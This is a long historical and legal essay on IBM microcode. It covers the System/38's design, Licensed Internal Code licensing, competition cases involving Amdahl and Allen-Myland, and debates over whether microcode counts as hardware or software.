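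Accounts differ on who first had the idea. IBM had spent years on a project called Future Systems, which was supposed to replace the System/360 family and used similar concepts. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with David L. Schleicher* (2006), Schleicher, a junior manager on the System/38, said that Rochester took over an architecture from IBM's East Coast laboratories. A moment later he said that everything had been "dreamt up, designed and produced here". Henry insisted that his group had developed the ideas independently. If Schleicher's first account is right, some of the reasons for the design may predate Henry's work on it.

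### Keeping out clone makers

Wayne Evans, a planner on the project, heard Henry give another motive at a meeting in Henry's conference room one winter, where supporters and opponents of the high-level interface were discussing whether it would be too slow. Evans's account is quoted in *Who is Glenn Henry?* (Steve, 2004), a post on a mailing list for users of these machines. According to Evans, Henry ended the argument by saying that the interface was the only choice, that it would protect IBM's investment "from the clone hardware vendors", and that anyone who disagreed could transfer to another department.

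Makers of mainframe clones designed processors that implemented IBM's published instruction set, and their customers could then use IBM's operating system. Cloning the System/38 would have been much harder. To run the CPF, a clone would have had to implement the Machine Interface, so its maker would first have had to write its own database, storage management and device software. If the maker copied the internal processor instead, it would have needed the vertical microcode, which IBM supplied only as part of its own machines.

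Evans heard Henry say this, so he is a good witness to what Henry told his staff. But he was writing from memory, and Henry may have given this reason only because it would end a long argument. In *Who is Glenn Henry?*, a post in the same mailing-list discussion, the consultant Barsa (2004) wrote that separating microcode from the CPF meant nobody could "knock off" the System/38, as competitors were doing with the System/360. Barsa had never met Henry, so his post shows mainly that this explanation had become familiar among people who worked with the machines.

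IBM's decision to charge for mainframe operating systems suggests that it was worried about clones at the time. Of its possible motives, protection against clones is also the one for which the name could have mattered most. A clone maker's customers could have used a system control program without a licence. A licensed program was a separate product, which those customers might have asked to buy. Code that was part of the machine raised neither problem. The truth behind the popular explanation may be that the categories IBM created in 1969 made the word "microcode" useful as a defence against clones. This is an inference from IBM's pricing rules, though, and testimony from the people who chose the word would be stronger evidence.

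### Speed, and the System/32

Speed is a less obvious motive, since critics thought the high-level interface would make the machine slow. But once IBM had chosen that interface, it had good reason to put heavily used functions below it. Henry wrote in 1978 that a database in microcode could fit closely with the hardware. Dahlby and colleagues added that sharing one implementation across the whole system reduced overhead, because separate programs no longer needed their own versions.

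Henry had already done something similar on the System/32, a desk-sized computer for small businesses that IBM announced in 1975. As he explained in Glenn's Computer Museum's *The IBM System/32*, its software used System/3 instructions, which its processor did not execute, so microcode had to imitate them. One microinstruction took 1.0 to 1.4 microseconds (five to seven clock pulses of 200 nanoseconds each), while a real System/3 needed about 1.5 microseconds to process a byte. But imitating a single System/3 instruction took many microinstructions, so the System/32 was slower.

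Henry therefore rewrote the part of the operating system that managed the disk in microcode, so that it ran directly on the processor and needed no imitation. He wrote the microcode himself, at home in the evenings during the 1972 Olympics, and tested it at night on an early model because the engineers needed the hardware during the day. He left most of the operating system unchanged. Henry believed that nobody at IBM had moved operating-system functions into microcode before.

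The System/32 is better evidence for why IBM used the name than any of the recollections about the System/38. IBM called the disk code part of the "system control program" before Henry moved it and microcode afterwards, and he moved it for speed. In 1972 IBM was giving system control programs away, so the new label could not have been a way to avoid charging separately for the code. The microcode was also much like an ordinary program. Henry described it as a simple set of 16-bit instructions that was not hard to write. By the time he began work on the System/38, his group was already used to calling such code microcode, even when it came from an operating system. The simplest explanation for the System/38 name is that the group kept using the term.

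The System/38 put much more into microcode than the System/32 had. Henry's System/32 work covered some disk functions, in a control store of 4,096 sixteen-bit words that could be doubled, and the code ran on a processor that IBM had built to control devices. The System/38's vertical microcode occupied main memory and did most of the work of an operating system. It also grew out of a project in which software people had unusual influence. The summary of an earlier interview, *Oral history interview with Glenn Henry* (Henry, 2001), describes the software as largely driving the definition of the hardware. Habit can explain how the word "microcode" came into use in Rochester, but it explains less well why IBM as a company was willing to announce a database as part of a machine. Protection against clones, and perhaps pricing, may well have contributed to that decision.

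### Licensed Internal Code

In 1988 IBM replaced the System/38 with the AS/400, which kept the Machine Interface and, at first, both layers of code beneath it. But IBM stopped calling the layers microcode and renamed them Horizontal and Vertical Licensed Internal Code.

The new name mattered for ownership. A customer who buys a machine owns its parts, and can claim to own the microcode if it is one of them. A licence only lets the customer use code that IBM still owns. In the glossary of *I/O Configuration Program (IOCP)*, a mainframe manual, IBM defined licensed microcode as microcode that it "does not sell as part of a machine, but licenses to the customer". In the glossary for its z9 mainframe, IBM called Licensed Internal Code "software". Tech Monitor reported that IBM also argued, in disputes over its mainframes, that microcode was software.

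IBM's *Agreement for Licensed Internal Code* (2004) defines Licensed Internal Code as microcode, start-up code, utility programs, device drivers, diagnostics and any other code that IBM delivers with a machine "for the purpose of enabling the machine's specified function(s)", except anything it supplies under a separate licence. This definition resembles the 1969 test of software "essential to run the hardware", but IBM had given that software away without a licence. Under the 2004 agreement, IBM or another company owned every copy, and customers accepted the terms by switching on the machine and using it. They could make backups, but they could not modify the code, translate it back into readable form or use it on another machine. They could pass it on only with the machine.

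Some of this code limited what the machine could do. IBM sold AS/400s that could handle more interactive work, meaning work for people at terminals, than the customer had paid for. Code known as the governor held interactive work to the level the customer had bought, and customers who wanted more paid IBM to raise the limit.

A program called Fast400 bypassed the governor. Tech Monitor reported that Fast400's American distributor promised to unlock "latent" capacity in customers' machines. According to *Fast400 Founder Sues Big Blue* (Morgan, 2004), Jim Stracka had started the company behind the program in 2001 under an assumed name, and sued IBM in May 2004. AS/400 users had argued for years about whether bypassing the governor was legal. Some pointed out that IBM has little say over what customers do with hardware they have bought, so the answer depended on whether the governor was hardware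 or software.

IBM's July 2004 agreement dealt with this situation. It introduced the term "Built-in-Capacity" for resources that were in a machine but that the customer did not yet have the right to use, and gave interactive processing capacity as an example. Customers agreed not to bypass the code that restricted it, or to let someone else's product do so. If they used more than they had paid for, they owed IBM the full current price of permanent, unrestricted use. The date suggests a connection with Stracka's suit but does not prove one. The parties later settled, and Fast400 went off the market, so no court decided whether an owner could remove such a limit.

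IBM's classification had changed along with its interests. In 1978 it benefited from treating low-level code as part of the machine, because competitors could not order the code separately and IBM could alter it freely. By 2004 it was more worried about customers who owned their machines and wanted to get more out of them. Those customers would have benefited if the code had counted as part of what they bought, whereas licensing it as software let IBM sell the machine and still control how much of it they used. IBM also rewrote much of the code for the PowerPC processors, but the 1988 change of name came before the rewrite and did not depend on it.

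IBM also tried to use the licence to gain more control over second-hand machines. *IBM Locks Down Licensed Internal Code On Power, Mainframe Systems* (Morgan, 2013) reported that in February 2013 IBM announced a new condition on machine code licences for its mainframes, Power servers and some storage systems. A licence could not pass to a new owner unless that owner signed an acceptance agreement. A server is of little use without its internal code, so a condition on the code is in practice a condition on reselling the hardware. IBM planned to apply the change from August 2013, postponed it in July, and dropped it early the next year, according to *Nevermind About That Power, Mainframe Microcode Contract* (Morgan, 2014).

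IBM's current definition, last modified in May 2024, uses the broader term "Machine Code", which includes Licensed Internal Code. Machine Code means all the code that IBM provides for a machine, except code under a different licence, such as IBM's operating systems. It also includes records and passwords that restrict the use of that code. The 2004 definition mentioned the purpose of the code. The current one does not, and IBM can move a program into or out of the category by changing its licence.

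## Microcode in the mainframe market and in competition cases

Unlike the System/38, IBM's mainframes had direct imitators. When IBM moved part of a mainframe operating system into microcode, the change affected how fast the imitators' machines ran that system, and sometimes whether they could run it at all. Several of the imitators complained to competition authorities, but the cases ended without a ruling on whether microcode was part of the machine.

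### Machines that ran IBM's software

From the late 1960s, leasing companies and specialist manufacturers offered disk drives, tape drives and printers that plugged into IBM's processors in place of IBM's own. Compatible memory came next, followed by complete processors in 1975. Gunton (1979), in *The Changing Equipment Market*, a report for large European computer users, noted that a customer could now assemble an entire system from other companies' equipment, taking only the software from IBM.

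Amdahl was the best-known maker of compatible processors. Its founder, Gene Amdahl, had helped design the System/360. Amdahl's machines competed with IBM's largest models and were air-cooled, so they didn't need the expensive water plumbing that IBM's did. Before IBM cut its prices sharply in the late 1970s, makers of compatible equipment could usually undercut its purchase prices by 30–40%.

Makers of compatible processors still depended on IBM for the operating system, which on large mainframes was usually MVS. IBM could change what MVS required of the processor.

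### Moving the operating system into microcode

In June 1976 IBM announced two mid-range mainframes, the System/370 Models 138 and 148, which had a feature named Extended Control Program Support (ECPS). It put the busiest parts of the operating system's kernel, the core that other programs rely on, into microcode. The method had four steps:

1. Engineers identified the stretches of kernel code that the processor used most.
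2. They rewrote each stretch in microcode and defined a new machine instruction to start it.
3. They placed the new instruction directly in front of the original code, with a list of addresses where the program could resume.
4. When the processor reached the new instruction, the microcode did the work and skipped the original code.

These machines averaged about ten microinstructions for each System/370 instruction. When engineers rewrote kernel code directly in microcode, each original instruction became roughly one microinstruction. If the rewritten code had taken up 40% of the processor's time, it would now need only 4% of the old total, and the whole workload would finish in 64% of the time. The actual gains were up to 20% with one of IBM's operating systems and up to 55% with another. The control store had room for only about 6 kilobytes of kernel code, so engineers had to choose carefully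 what to move.

IBM left the original code in place, so the same operating system could also run, though more slowly, on machines without ECPS. When the operating system started up, it checked whether the processor had the feature. If not, it overwrote each new instruction with a "no-operation", which does nothing, and the processor went on to the original code.

IBM later did something similar for MVS on the 3033, one of its largest mainframes. This time the new version of MVS would run only on machines that had the new microcode. A competitor whose processor did not recognise the instructions had to find another way to carry them out, or its customers could not use the new release. It could not start this work until it knew what the instructions did, and even if it succeeded, its machine might be slower.

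### Amdahl's assist software and macrocode

Amdahl was badly placed to respond because it had built its 470 series processors entirely from hardwired circuits, so it could not add an instruction by loading new microcode. According to Gunton, other makers had chosen microcode so that they could follow IBM as closely as possible.

Amdahl solved this by carrying out the new instructions in software. Its *MVS/SP Assist Release 1.0 Software Logic Manual* (1982) explains the method. When a processor is given an instruction it does not support, it stops and passes control to an error routine in the operating system. IBM had already added a module to this routine for machines that lacked one group of new instructions, the 3033 Extension. The module checked whether the instruction belonged to the group and, if so, simulated it. Amdahl replaced the module with its own, which also handled an earlier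 group, the Extended Facility, and dealt with different instructions in different ways.

| New instruction | What it did | What Amdahl's software did |
|---|---|---|
| SVC Assist | sped up the handling of programs' requests to MVS | overwrote it with no-operations, so that ordinary MVS code did the work |
| Obtain Local Lock | reserved shared data so that two tasks could not change it at once | replaced it, the first time it came up, with a jump to Amdahl's own routine |
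| Fix Page | kept a page of data in main memory | simulated it, handling all the requested pages at once, where IBM's microcode handled one |
| Program Call | let a program call another in a separate address space | simulated it, with a shortcut for IBM's usual way of coding the call |

Amdahl wrote that most of its simulations were faster than IBM's. It also had to patch MVS's start-up code, because MVS/SP would not start on a processor without the Extended Facility.

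Amdahl built a more permanent solution, called macrocode, for its next family of machines, the 580. Macrocode ran below the operating system, in a special processor state with its own registers and instructions. Every interrupt went to macrocode first, so it could simulate a new IBM instruction without any change to MVS. It could also divide one machine into up to four "domains", each running its own operating system. Macrocode closely resembled the System/38's vertical microcode.

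### Faster machines or a barrier to competitors

IBM had a good engineering reason to move kernel code into microcode on the Models 138 and 148, because the move removed about nine-tenths of the work in the parts that moved. The reason was much weaker on the 3033, which needed only about one microinstruction for each ordinary instruction, so moving existing code into microcode saved little or no time. However, some of the new instructions, Program Call and its companions, gave programs a new way to work across separate address spaces, and IBM could reasonably want to build a new version of MVS around them.

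Gunton's 1979 report listed three tactics that IBM could use against makers of compatible equipment. One was "to distort the boundary between hardware and software" by putting system software into microcode. Competitors without the same microcode would lose either compatibility or speed, and might have to keep sending their customers updates. Gunton added that IBM had already hinted it would use this tactic.

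He did not expect the tactic to work especially well, because IBM would have to update its own older models too. Customers with compatible processors would be no worse off than those with "obsolete" IBM machines. Amdahl's assist software is evidence that he was right, as it also supported several older IBM models that lacked the new instructions. Gene Amdahl was equally confident in public. Asked about a rumoured new IBM range, he said that any changes that were reasonable for users would be "well within the capabilities of Amdahl Corporation". But he had investors and customers to reassure, and his answer did not cover changes that were unreasonable for users.

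Economists also disagreed about whether IBM had enough power for such a tactic to matter. Vickers (2008), in *A Tale of Two EC Cases*, quotes the view of Franklin Fisher, IBM's chief economic witness in the US government's suit, that IBM "had no monopoly to protect" and that its bundling could not have produced one. Vickers had also worked for IBM's side, as a junior economist on its European defence, but he thinks IBM did have market power for a time because its architecture had become a standard. Moving between IBM-compatible machines was fairly cheap for a customer, but moving to a different architecture could mean rewriting programs.

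American courts gave IBM wide freedom to redesign its products. CalComp, which made disk drives and other equipment for IBM's machines, argued that IBM had used new designs to tie products together. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1979. As Vickers summarises the ruling, IBM could reasonably redesign its products to make them more attractive, and had no duty to help CalComp survive.

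The design of ECPS in 1976 may help separate the two motives, because it shows that IBM knew how to add instructions that made its own machines faster while still letting the operating system run on machines without them. Speed can explain why IBM created the new instructions, but not why MVS/SP would not start without the Extended Facility. IBM may have had an innocent reason for this requirement too, since keeping two versions of each routine takes extra programming and testing. It also supplied software to simulate the 3033 Extension, which it is unlikely to have done if its only aim had been to keep MVS off other processors. The evidence fits a real improvement that IBM had little incentive to make easy for competitors.

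### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Economic Community, began investigating IBM in the 1970s. Raines (1984), in *Common Market Competition Policy as a Strategic Planning Issue for Transnational Firms*, names five complainants, all subsidiaries of American companies, including Amdahl and Memorex. They alleged that IBM was slow to update and correct its programs for customers who ran them on other companies' hardware. Amdahl also accused IBM's sales staff of spreading "fear, uncertainty, and doubt". IBM would announce a new software product but not explain how it worked with the hardware until it shipped, so until then customers could not be sure that an Amdahl machine would run it.

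In December 1980 the Commission sent IBM a formal statement of objections, 378 pages long. It considered IBM dominant in the supply of processors and basic software for the System/370, and alleged that IBM had abused this position in four ways:

- including main memory in the price of its processors,
- including basic software in the price,
- withholding information about interfaces, and
- refusing to supply certain software installation services to customers with other companies' processors.

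The objection about memory raised the same kind of question as microcode. Smaller components had allowed IBM to put a large amount of main memory inside the processor's cabinet, and competitors that sold memory separately complained that this shut them out. IBM replied that a processor and its memory had always been a single product. According to Vickers, it argued that no customers wanted processors without memory, and that engineers should design its products, "not … lawyers or the Commission". Competition may also have motivated IBM. Gunton reproduced price data showing that IBM had responded to competitors' cheaper memory by cutting its memory prices and charging more for processors.

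IBM's policy was to give competitors no details of an interface change until it shipped the new product to its first customer. IBM defended this as a reward for innovation, arguing that earlier disclosure would let competitors copy its products sooner without paying the original development costs, and so give IBM less reason to invest. Its lawyers used diagrams of a Rubik's Cube to argue that the way the pieces fit together was the real invention. The lawyers also pointed out, as Raines notes, that American judges had repeatedly found that IBM did not have to disclose technical details before shipment.

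The Commission drafted a decision but never issued it. On 1 August 1984 IBM signed an undertaking (a set of formal promises), and the Commission suspended the case. Vickers sets out the main terms. For new System/370 hardware, IBM would supply interface information within 120 days of announcing a product or when the product became generally available, whichever came first. For new software, it would supply the information as soon as the interfaces were reasonably stable. It would also disclose what competitors needed to connect their systems to its networks, and would offer System/370 processors with only enough memory for testing. IBM could charge a reasonable royalty for information protected by intellectual property law. It did not have to reveal the internal design of its products, or interfaces that existed only between particular parts of two products.

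IBM had eventually disclosed the new MVS instructions. Amdahl's 1982 manual lists IBM's publication on the System/370 assists for MVS among its references. The undertaking mattered because it could make IBM disclose instructions earlier. Under IBM's earlier policy, a competitor might learn about a new instruction only on the day IBM delivered the first machine that used it. The 120-day limit ran from the announcement, which could come much earlier than delivery. Customers waited two or three years for some of the machines IBM announced in the late 1970s.

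The undertaking's effect is hard to judge. In *IBM to help others*, a newspaper report from August 1984, IBM's chairman, John Opel, said that it did not require "significant changes in how we do business". Opel had a reason to play down the concessions, but the Commission's own staff soon had doubts too. Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) quoted Colin Overbury, who ran the Commission's work on computer competition, as saying that the undertaking might not be very useful at that stage. Nobody had yet asked IBM for more details of its new Sierra mainframes. By late 1988, however, both sides called the arrangement "an effective vehicle" for resolving questions about connecting other companies' machines, according to the Associated Press' *IBM Extends Pact to Aid European Firms* (1988), and IBM agreed to extend it.

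### Disclosure as a remedy

The undertaking did not require anyone to decide whether microcode was hardware or software, and the Commission never ruled on the question. A duty to disclose interfaces applies where one company's product has to work with another's, so it works wherever the line between hardware and software is drawn. If IBM moved part of MVS into microcode and created an instruction to start it, the maker of a compatible processor would need that instruction's specification to run MVS, whether IBM called the code behind it part of the processor or part of the operating system.

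A company can still avoid the disclosure duty by redesigning its products. If IBM had placed a connection entirely between its own components, it could have claimed the exception for internal interfaces. Disclosure also gives competitors only a description of what their products must do. They still have to build those products, and a specification is of little use to them if it arrives after customers have placed their orders.

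European regulators investigated IBM's mainframe business again a generation later. According to eWeek's *IBM, EU Settle Antitrust Issues Around Mainframe Business*, three software companies complained that IBM had tied its operating system to its System z machines, but they withdrew their complaints in August 2011. The Commission also investigated how IBM treated independent companies that maintained its mainframes. IBM offered to make spare parts and technical information more easily available to these companies for five years. This remedy also did not depend on where hardware ended and software began.

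### Parts and labour in Allen-Myland v. IBM

A U.S. dispute about mainframe upgrades produced a test that could have applied to microcode. Allen-Myland, an engineering company, reconfigured used IBM mainframes, mostly for leasing firms. IBM often took months to install an upgrade, while Allen-Myland could do it in a few days. Either company could do the work as long as IBM sold the parts separately.

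In 1980 IBM introduced the 308X series, which packed its circuits into dense, water-cooled modules. Upgrades now involved fewer parts and much less labour. IBM began to charge a single price for the new parts and their installation, and kept the old modules. *Allen-Myland, Inc. v. Intern. Business Machines* (1988), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, explains that this policy covered only upgrades that required removing and returning parts. A customer who hired Allen-Myland for one of these upgrades still had to pay for IBM's labour. Allen-Myland sued, claiming that IBM had tied installation to the parts. IBM said it was short of manufacturing capacity and wanted to refurbish the old modules.

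The district court ruled for IBM in 1988. It found that IBM's market share was too small for the tie to be automatically illegal. It also found that the new technology, rather than the pricing, had destroyed Allen-Myland's business, since labour by then made up only 1.2% of the price of an average upgrade.

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit set this judgment aside in *Allen-Myland, Inc. v. Int'l Bus. Mach. Corp.* (1994). It thought the lower court had counted too many products as competing with IBM's mainframes, which had reduced IBM's calculated market share from as much as 79% to under 34.4%. It also let the lower court consider whether customers were locked in because moving their programs to another kind of computer would cost too much. For the labour, 1.2% of a market worth more than $2 billion was over $20 million, which was enough to matter. Tech Monitor reported that the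 Supreme Court refused to hear IBM's appeal in December 1994, so the case went back to the district court.

The Third Circuit used a test from a Supreme Court case about hospitals and anaesthetists to decide whether parts and installation were one product or two. The answer depends on whether enough customers want to buy them separately to make separate sale efficient, "not on the functional relation between them". Allen-Myland's earlier success was conclusive evidence that such demand had once existed. Leasing firms had paid extra for speed, and one paid $25,000 to $30,000 for a job that would have cost about $2,400 at IBM's labour rates.

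Under this test, calling something microcode would have made very little difference. For the System/38's built-in database, a court would have needed to decide only whether enough customers wanted to choose a database separately from the machine, not whether the database was hardware. Neither court applied the test this way, because the alleged tie was between parts and labour. Microcode came into the dispute mainly through IBM's counterclaims, including one for copyright infringement. IBM had registered the microcode of its 3090 mainframes with the US Copyright Office in November 1986, according to The IT Law Wiki.

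## What separates hardware from software, and when a definition can be avoided

IBM's copyright claim against Allen-Myland depended on microcode being a program. Tech Monitor reported that Allen-Myland answered that it was part of the machine, so customers should be free to alter it. IBM itself had treated the System/38's microcode as part of the machine in 1978. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several general tests for telling hardware from software, but none works in every case. Judges and legislators have mostly managed without one by looking at the purpose of the particular law, though this leaves companies some freedom to choose whichever classification suits them.

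### Five criteria and three awkward components

Almost any criterion will sort a steel cabinet from a payroll program. Three components in between are harder:

- Read-only memory (ROM) has contents that the maker fixes during manufacture. Intel stored the microcode of its 8086 processor in ROM.
- Loadable microcode, such as that of the System/370 Model 145, enters the machine each time somebody switches it on.
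- A reprogrammable chip, usually of a type called a field-programmable gate array, leaves the factory as a grid of small logic circuits joined by switches. Its buyer loads a file that sets the switches, and the chip then works as the circuit that the file describes. Another file makes it a different circuit.

The most familiar criterion is that hardware is physical and software is abstract. The philosopher James Moor objected in 1978 that people once entered programs by pulling and pushing levers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Rapaport's *Philosophy of Computer Science* adds that early programmers often wired their programs into the machine. All three components above hold an abstract pattern in physical form, so this criterion can't separate them.

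A second criterion is whether somebody can change the thing. *Hardware and Software* notes that a machine's state changes constantly as it runs but its form hardly ever does, whereas a program usually stays the same while it runs and is easy to change between runs. By this criterion, the ROM is hardware and the loadable microcode is software. The circuit inside a reprogrammable chip is also software, even though it works as a circuit. Rapaport quotes the engineer Frank Vahid's remark that processors and memories "can actually be quite soft".

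One could instead ask whether the seller supplied the thing with the machine or the customer added it later. Anyone can check this from an invoice, but the answer depends on how the seller does business. By this criterion, IBM's operating systems would have turned from hardware into software in the 1970s, when IBM began to charge for them, without any change to their code. The classification would also vary for the file that configures a reprogrammable chip. An engineer who buys a blank chip adds the file later, but a company that sells the chip inside a finished product supplies both together.

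The fourth criterion, whether the machine needs the thing, is the one IBM used in 1969. It is no clearer for chips than it was for operating systems. An 8086 can't carry out its instructions without its microcode. A reprogrammable chip also needs a configuration file to do anything useful, but no particular file is essential.

Engineers would probably prefer the last criterion, which counts as hardware everything below a chosen interface, such as the instruction set. An interface has a written specification, so people can usually agree on which side of it something lies. They may not agree on which interface to use, because a machine can have several, as the System/38 did. A reprogrammable chip has no instruction set unless somebody loads a design that includes one.

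| Criterion | 8086 microcode in ROM | Model 145 loadable microcode | Configuration file for a reprogrammable chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or abstract | both | both | both |
| Fixed or changeable | hardware | software | software |
| Supplied or added | hardware | hardware | depends on the seller |
| Essential or optional | hardware | hardware | unclear |
| Below or above the instruction set | hardware | hardware | often no instruction set |

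By a majority vote of these criteria, the 8086's microcode is hardware. Two federal judges nevertheless held that it was a computer program.

### Moor, Suber and their critics

Moor thought the distinction between hardware and software was useful in practice but did not mark a difference between two kinds of thing. Rapaport sets out Moor's definitions. A program is a set of instructions that a computer can follow to perform an activity. For a given person and computer, software is the programs that will run on the computer and whose instructions that person can change. Everything else in the computer is hardware for that person.

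Moor's definition repairs the second criterion by specifying who must be able to make the change. The System/38's vertical microcode was software for the engineers in Rochester who could rewrite it, and hardware for customers, who could not. The definition allows both descriptions to be true. It also has odd consequences. Rapaport points out that a program written in Java would be hardware for somebody who doesn't know Java, and wiring would be software for a technician who could rewire it.

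The definition is also unclear about what "can change" means. IBM's 2004 licence forbade customers to alter the code that limited their machines' capacity, but the makers of Fast400 had found a way to bypass the limit. That code may have been software for a skilled customer if "can" means "is able to", but it was hardware if "can" means "is allowed to". A law that adopted Moor's definition would let a manufacturer turn software into hardware by locking it or by adding a clause to the contract. Moor, however, was describing how people use the words, not proposing a statute.

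Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, went much further than Moor and argued that software is simply pattern. As Rapaport reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Software consists of arrays of symbols, and an array of symbols can carry information to a machine designed to read it.
2. No pattern is noise to every possible machine, because some machine and language could always give it an interpretation.
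3. Any pattern can take a physical form.
4. A digital pattern can reproduce any other pattern as accurately as one likes.
5. Some possible machine could therefore read and execute any text, so any text is software.

On this view hardware is a special case of software. Suber still thought that software differs in practice, because people can alter it and move it from one machine to another. Rapaport objects that Suber starts from the claim that all software is text and ends with its converse, that all text is software. He also asks what it would mean to execute a text that contains no instructions, such as a chapter of his own book. The objection is a good one if "software" is meant in the programmer's sense. Suber's conclusion would be even less help to a legislator, who can't attach a duty to a class that includes every text ever written. But Suber was right that the same pattern can pass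 from paper to disk to ROM, which is a good reason not to base a legal class on the storage medium.

Other philosophers asked what kind of thing software is. Colburn's *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (1999) called it a "concrete abstraction", because programmers describe it in text and machines execute it in circuits. Rapaport wonders whether that is one thing or two. Irmak's *Software is an abstract artifact* compared it to a musical work, which is abstract even though someone created it at a particular time. Steinhart's *The Existence of Software* responded to such views by arguing that a computer virus and a document on a hard drive are physical objects with locations.

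Duncan (2017) replied most directly to both Moor and Suber, arguing that a clear distinction is possible. He defines a program as a specification made up of instructions in a programming language, recorded in something people designed so that a machine could read the instructions. He defines hardware as an artifact whose operation produces the result of a calculation. By this test the ROM chip is hardware and the microcode recorded in it is a program, which seems right. The System/38's vertical microcode, most of which IBM wrote in an ordinary programming language, would plainly be software. The reprogrammable chip is harder to classify, even with Duncan's definitions. Its file sets switches, and the chip doesn't read the file one instruction at a time, so it is arguable whether the file contains instructions at all.

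Duncan's test would be the best of these for cataloguing the parts of a computer, though Rapaport suspects that hardware and software may lie on a continuum. Even if Duncan is right about what software is, it doesn't follow that every law should treat software the same way.

### Copyright: NEC v. Intel and Allen-Myland

In the early 1980s the Japanese company NEC made licensed copies of Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors. It then designed its own V-series chips, which carried out the same instruction set with microcode NEC had written. In December 1984 NEC asked a federal court in California to declare that its chips did not infringe Intel's copyrights, and Intel counterclaimed. Intel complained only about the microcode, not about NEC's use of the instruction set.

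NEC had a good reason to call the microcode hardware, because it held a licence to Intel's patents. The Los Angeles Times (1988) explained that NEC could rely on this licence to sell its chips if the court found that microcode was part of the hardware. If microcode was a program, Intel could claim a copyright in it that the patent licence didn't cover.

In 1980, Congress defined a computer program as a set of instructions "to be used directly or indirectly in a computer" to produce a certain result. Judge Ingram, the first judge in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, found in 1986 that the 8086 microcode met this definition, partly because he could see no difference between writing microcode and writing any other program. He also found that storing a program in ROM doesn't change its nature. Witnesses had told him about another computer, the QM-1, whose microcode could be written by either the manufacturer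 or the user. Microcode written by a user was a computer program, and it would be strange if the same kind of code were something else when the manufacturer wrote it.

Ingram later had to leave the case because of an interest in Intel stock, and Judge Gray replaced him. NEC argued again that microcode helps define the computer, and that a defining part of a computer cannot also be used "in" one. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, called this argument "semi-semantical" and held that the microcode was a program, whatever its function in the machine.

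NEC's argument deserved a fuller answer than that. If "the computer" means the machine that carries out the 8086 instruction set, NEC was right that the microcode helps to make it, because that machine doesn't exist until the microcode is in place. If "the computer" means the circuits that read the microcode, the microcode is used in it. The same choice arises with the System/38. Gray could choose the second reading because copyright protects authors' work from copying, and a sequence of instructions is just as easy to copy wherever it sits in the machine.

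Intel won this point but lost the case. Ingram had found that 10.3% of the relevant chips were distributed without a copyright notice but had excused the omission. Gray ruled that it forfeited Intel's copyright, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. Tech Monitor reported that he also found that NEC had not infringed the copyright. Courts had not always accepted that copyright could protect code in ROM. In 1979, a federal court applying an older copyright statute had treated the ROM in a chess-playing computer as a machine part that copyright did not protect.

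Congress dealt with chip layouts separately. A layout is the pattern of a chip's circuits, but designers encode it as a long list of coordinates, so some companies had hoped to protect it by claiming that the list was a literary work. Notes to a reprint of Gray's opinion explain that Congress created a special form of protection in 1984 and did not want anyone to pass off chip layouts as ordinary copyright works. Legislators thus foresaw that people might use the copyright label to get around the new scheme's limits.

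The copyright ruling in Allen-Myland's case followed the same approach as Gray's. Allen-Myland sometimes split one of IBM's 3090 mainframes into two smaller ones, and each needed its own microcode. *Allen-Myland v. International Business Machines Corp* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1990) describes the 3090's microcode as stored on disk units and containing information about the system's configuration. Allen-Myland copied the microcode for one of the two machines instead of obtaining a second set from IBM. The judge held that this infringed IBM's copyright. Tech Monitor reported that he also found the company had put misleading labels on its copies to make customers believe they came from IBM. He later reaffirmed the copyright ruling and added that Allen-Myland owed IBM several million dollars in contractual fees.

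In the same dispute, the judge ruled that IBM's pricing of the microcode violated the 1956 consent decree. Tech Monitor reported that IBM asked the Justice Department to intervene, partly because the decree did not mention microcode. The decree mainly governed how IBM sold and leased its machines, so the judge had apparently decided that, for this purpose, rules written for machines covered microcode. If so, he treated the same code both as a copyrighted program and as something IBM had to price like part of a machine. The two rulings are compatible, because a company can own the copyright in a program and still have to supply it on fair terms to people who can't use their machines without it.

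### Patents, exports and taxes

Copyright protects a text, while a patent protects an invention such as a machine or a process. People who wanted patents for programs therefore had to describe them as machines. *Intangible Machines*, Brad Sherman's history of the subject, recounts how companies on both sides described programs in whatever way suited their interests.

Independent software companies such as Applied Data Research wanted patents to protect themselves from IBM and other large manufacturers, which could copy their programs and give them away. The software companies argued that a general-purpose computer is only a collection of unrelated parts until somebody loads a program, which turns it into a new machine for controlling stock or preparing tax returns. One lawyer called the programmed computer "structurally different" because its memory elements were arranged differently.

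The hardware manufacturers, who did not want programs to be patentable, replied that a computer remains the same machine whatever program it runs, just as a player piano remains the same piano when its owner changes the music roll. Lawyers argued over this analogy before the Supreme Court in *Gottschalk v. Benson*, a case about a method for converting numbers from one form to another. Justice White asked whether a computer was a different machine once programmed. The government's lawyer, who opposed the patent, said it was "precisely the same machine".

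Both sides were partly right, because loading a program changes the physical state of the memory but leaves the processor and the other circuits as they were. Whether that makes a "new machine" depends on how much change is enough, and there is no physical threshold for that. The Supreme Court refused the patent in 1972, mainly because it would in practice have covered a mathematical procedure, and left open whether other programs could be patented.

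IBM argued in that case that programming "does not vary the actual nature of the computer". Six years later it announced a computer with a database built into its microcode. It also registered many of its programs for copyright. IBM and another manufacturer, Burroughs, accounted for 971 of the 1,205 programs registered between 1964 and January 1977. Sherman calls both sides' arguments "strategic and self-serving". One complaint in the 1969 antitrust litigation accused IBM of obtaining patents for systems based on software "but disguised as hardware".

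Some legal scholars concluded that neither copyright nor patents suited software. Rapaport summarises a 1994 article in which Pamela Samuelson and colleagues described programs as machines made out of text. They thought copyright was a poor fit because it doesn't protect how a machine behaves, and patents because they require a real advance over earlier inventions, whereas most improvements to programs are small.

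US export controls once made an even stranger distinction, between code in print and code on a disk. The State Department let Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code of several ciphers, be exported freely because it was openly published. It refused permission to export a floppy disk with the same code. This had some logic, since a computer can use a disk immediately but somebody has to type in or scan a printed page. But the book had long been abroad, and all of its code was on the internet.

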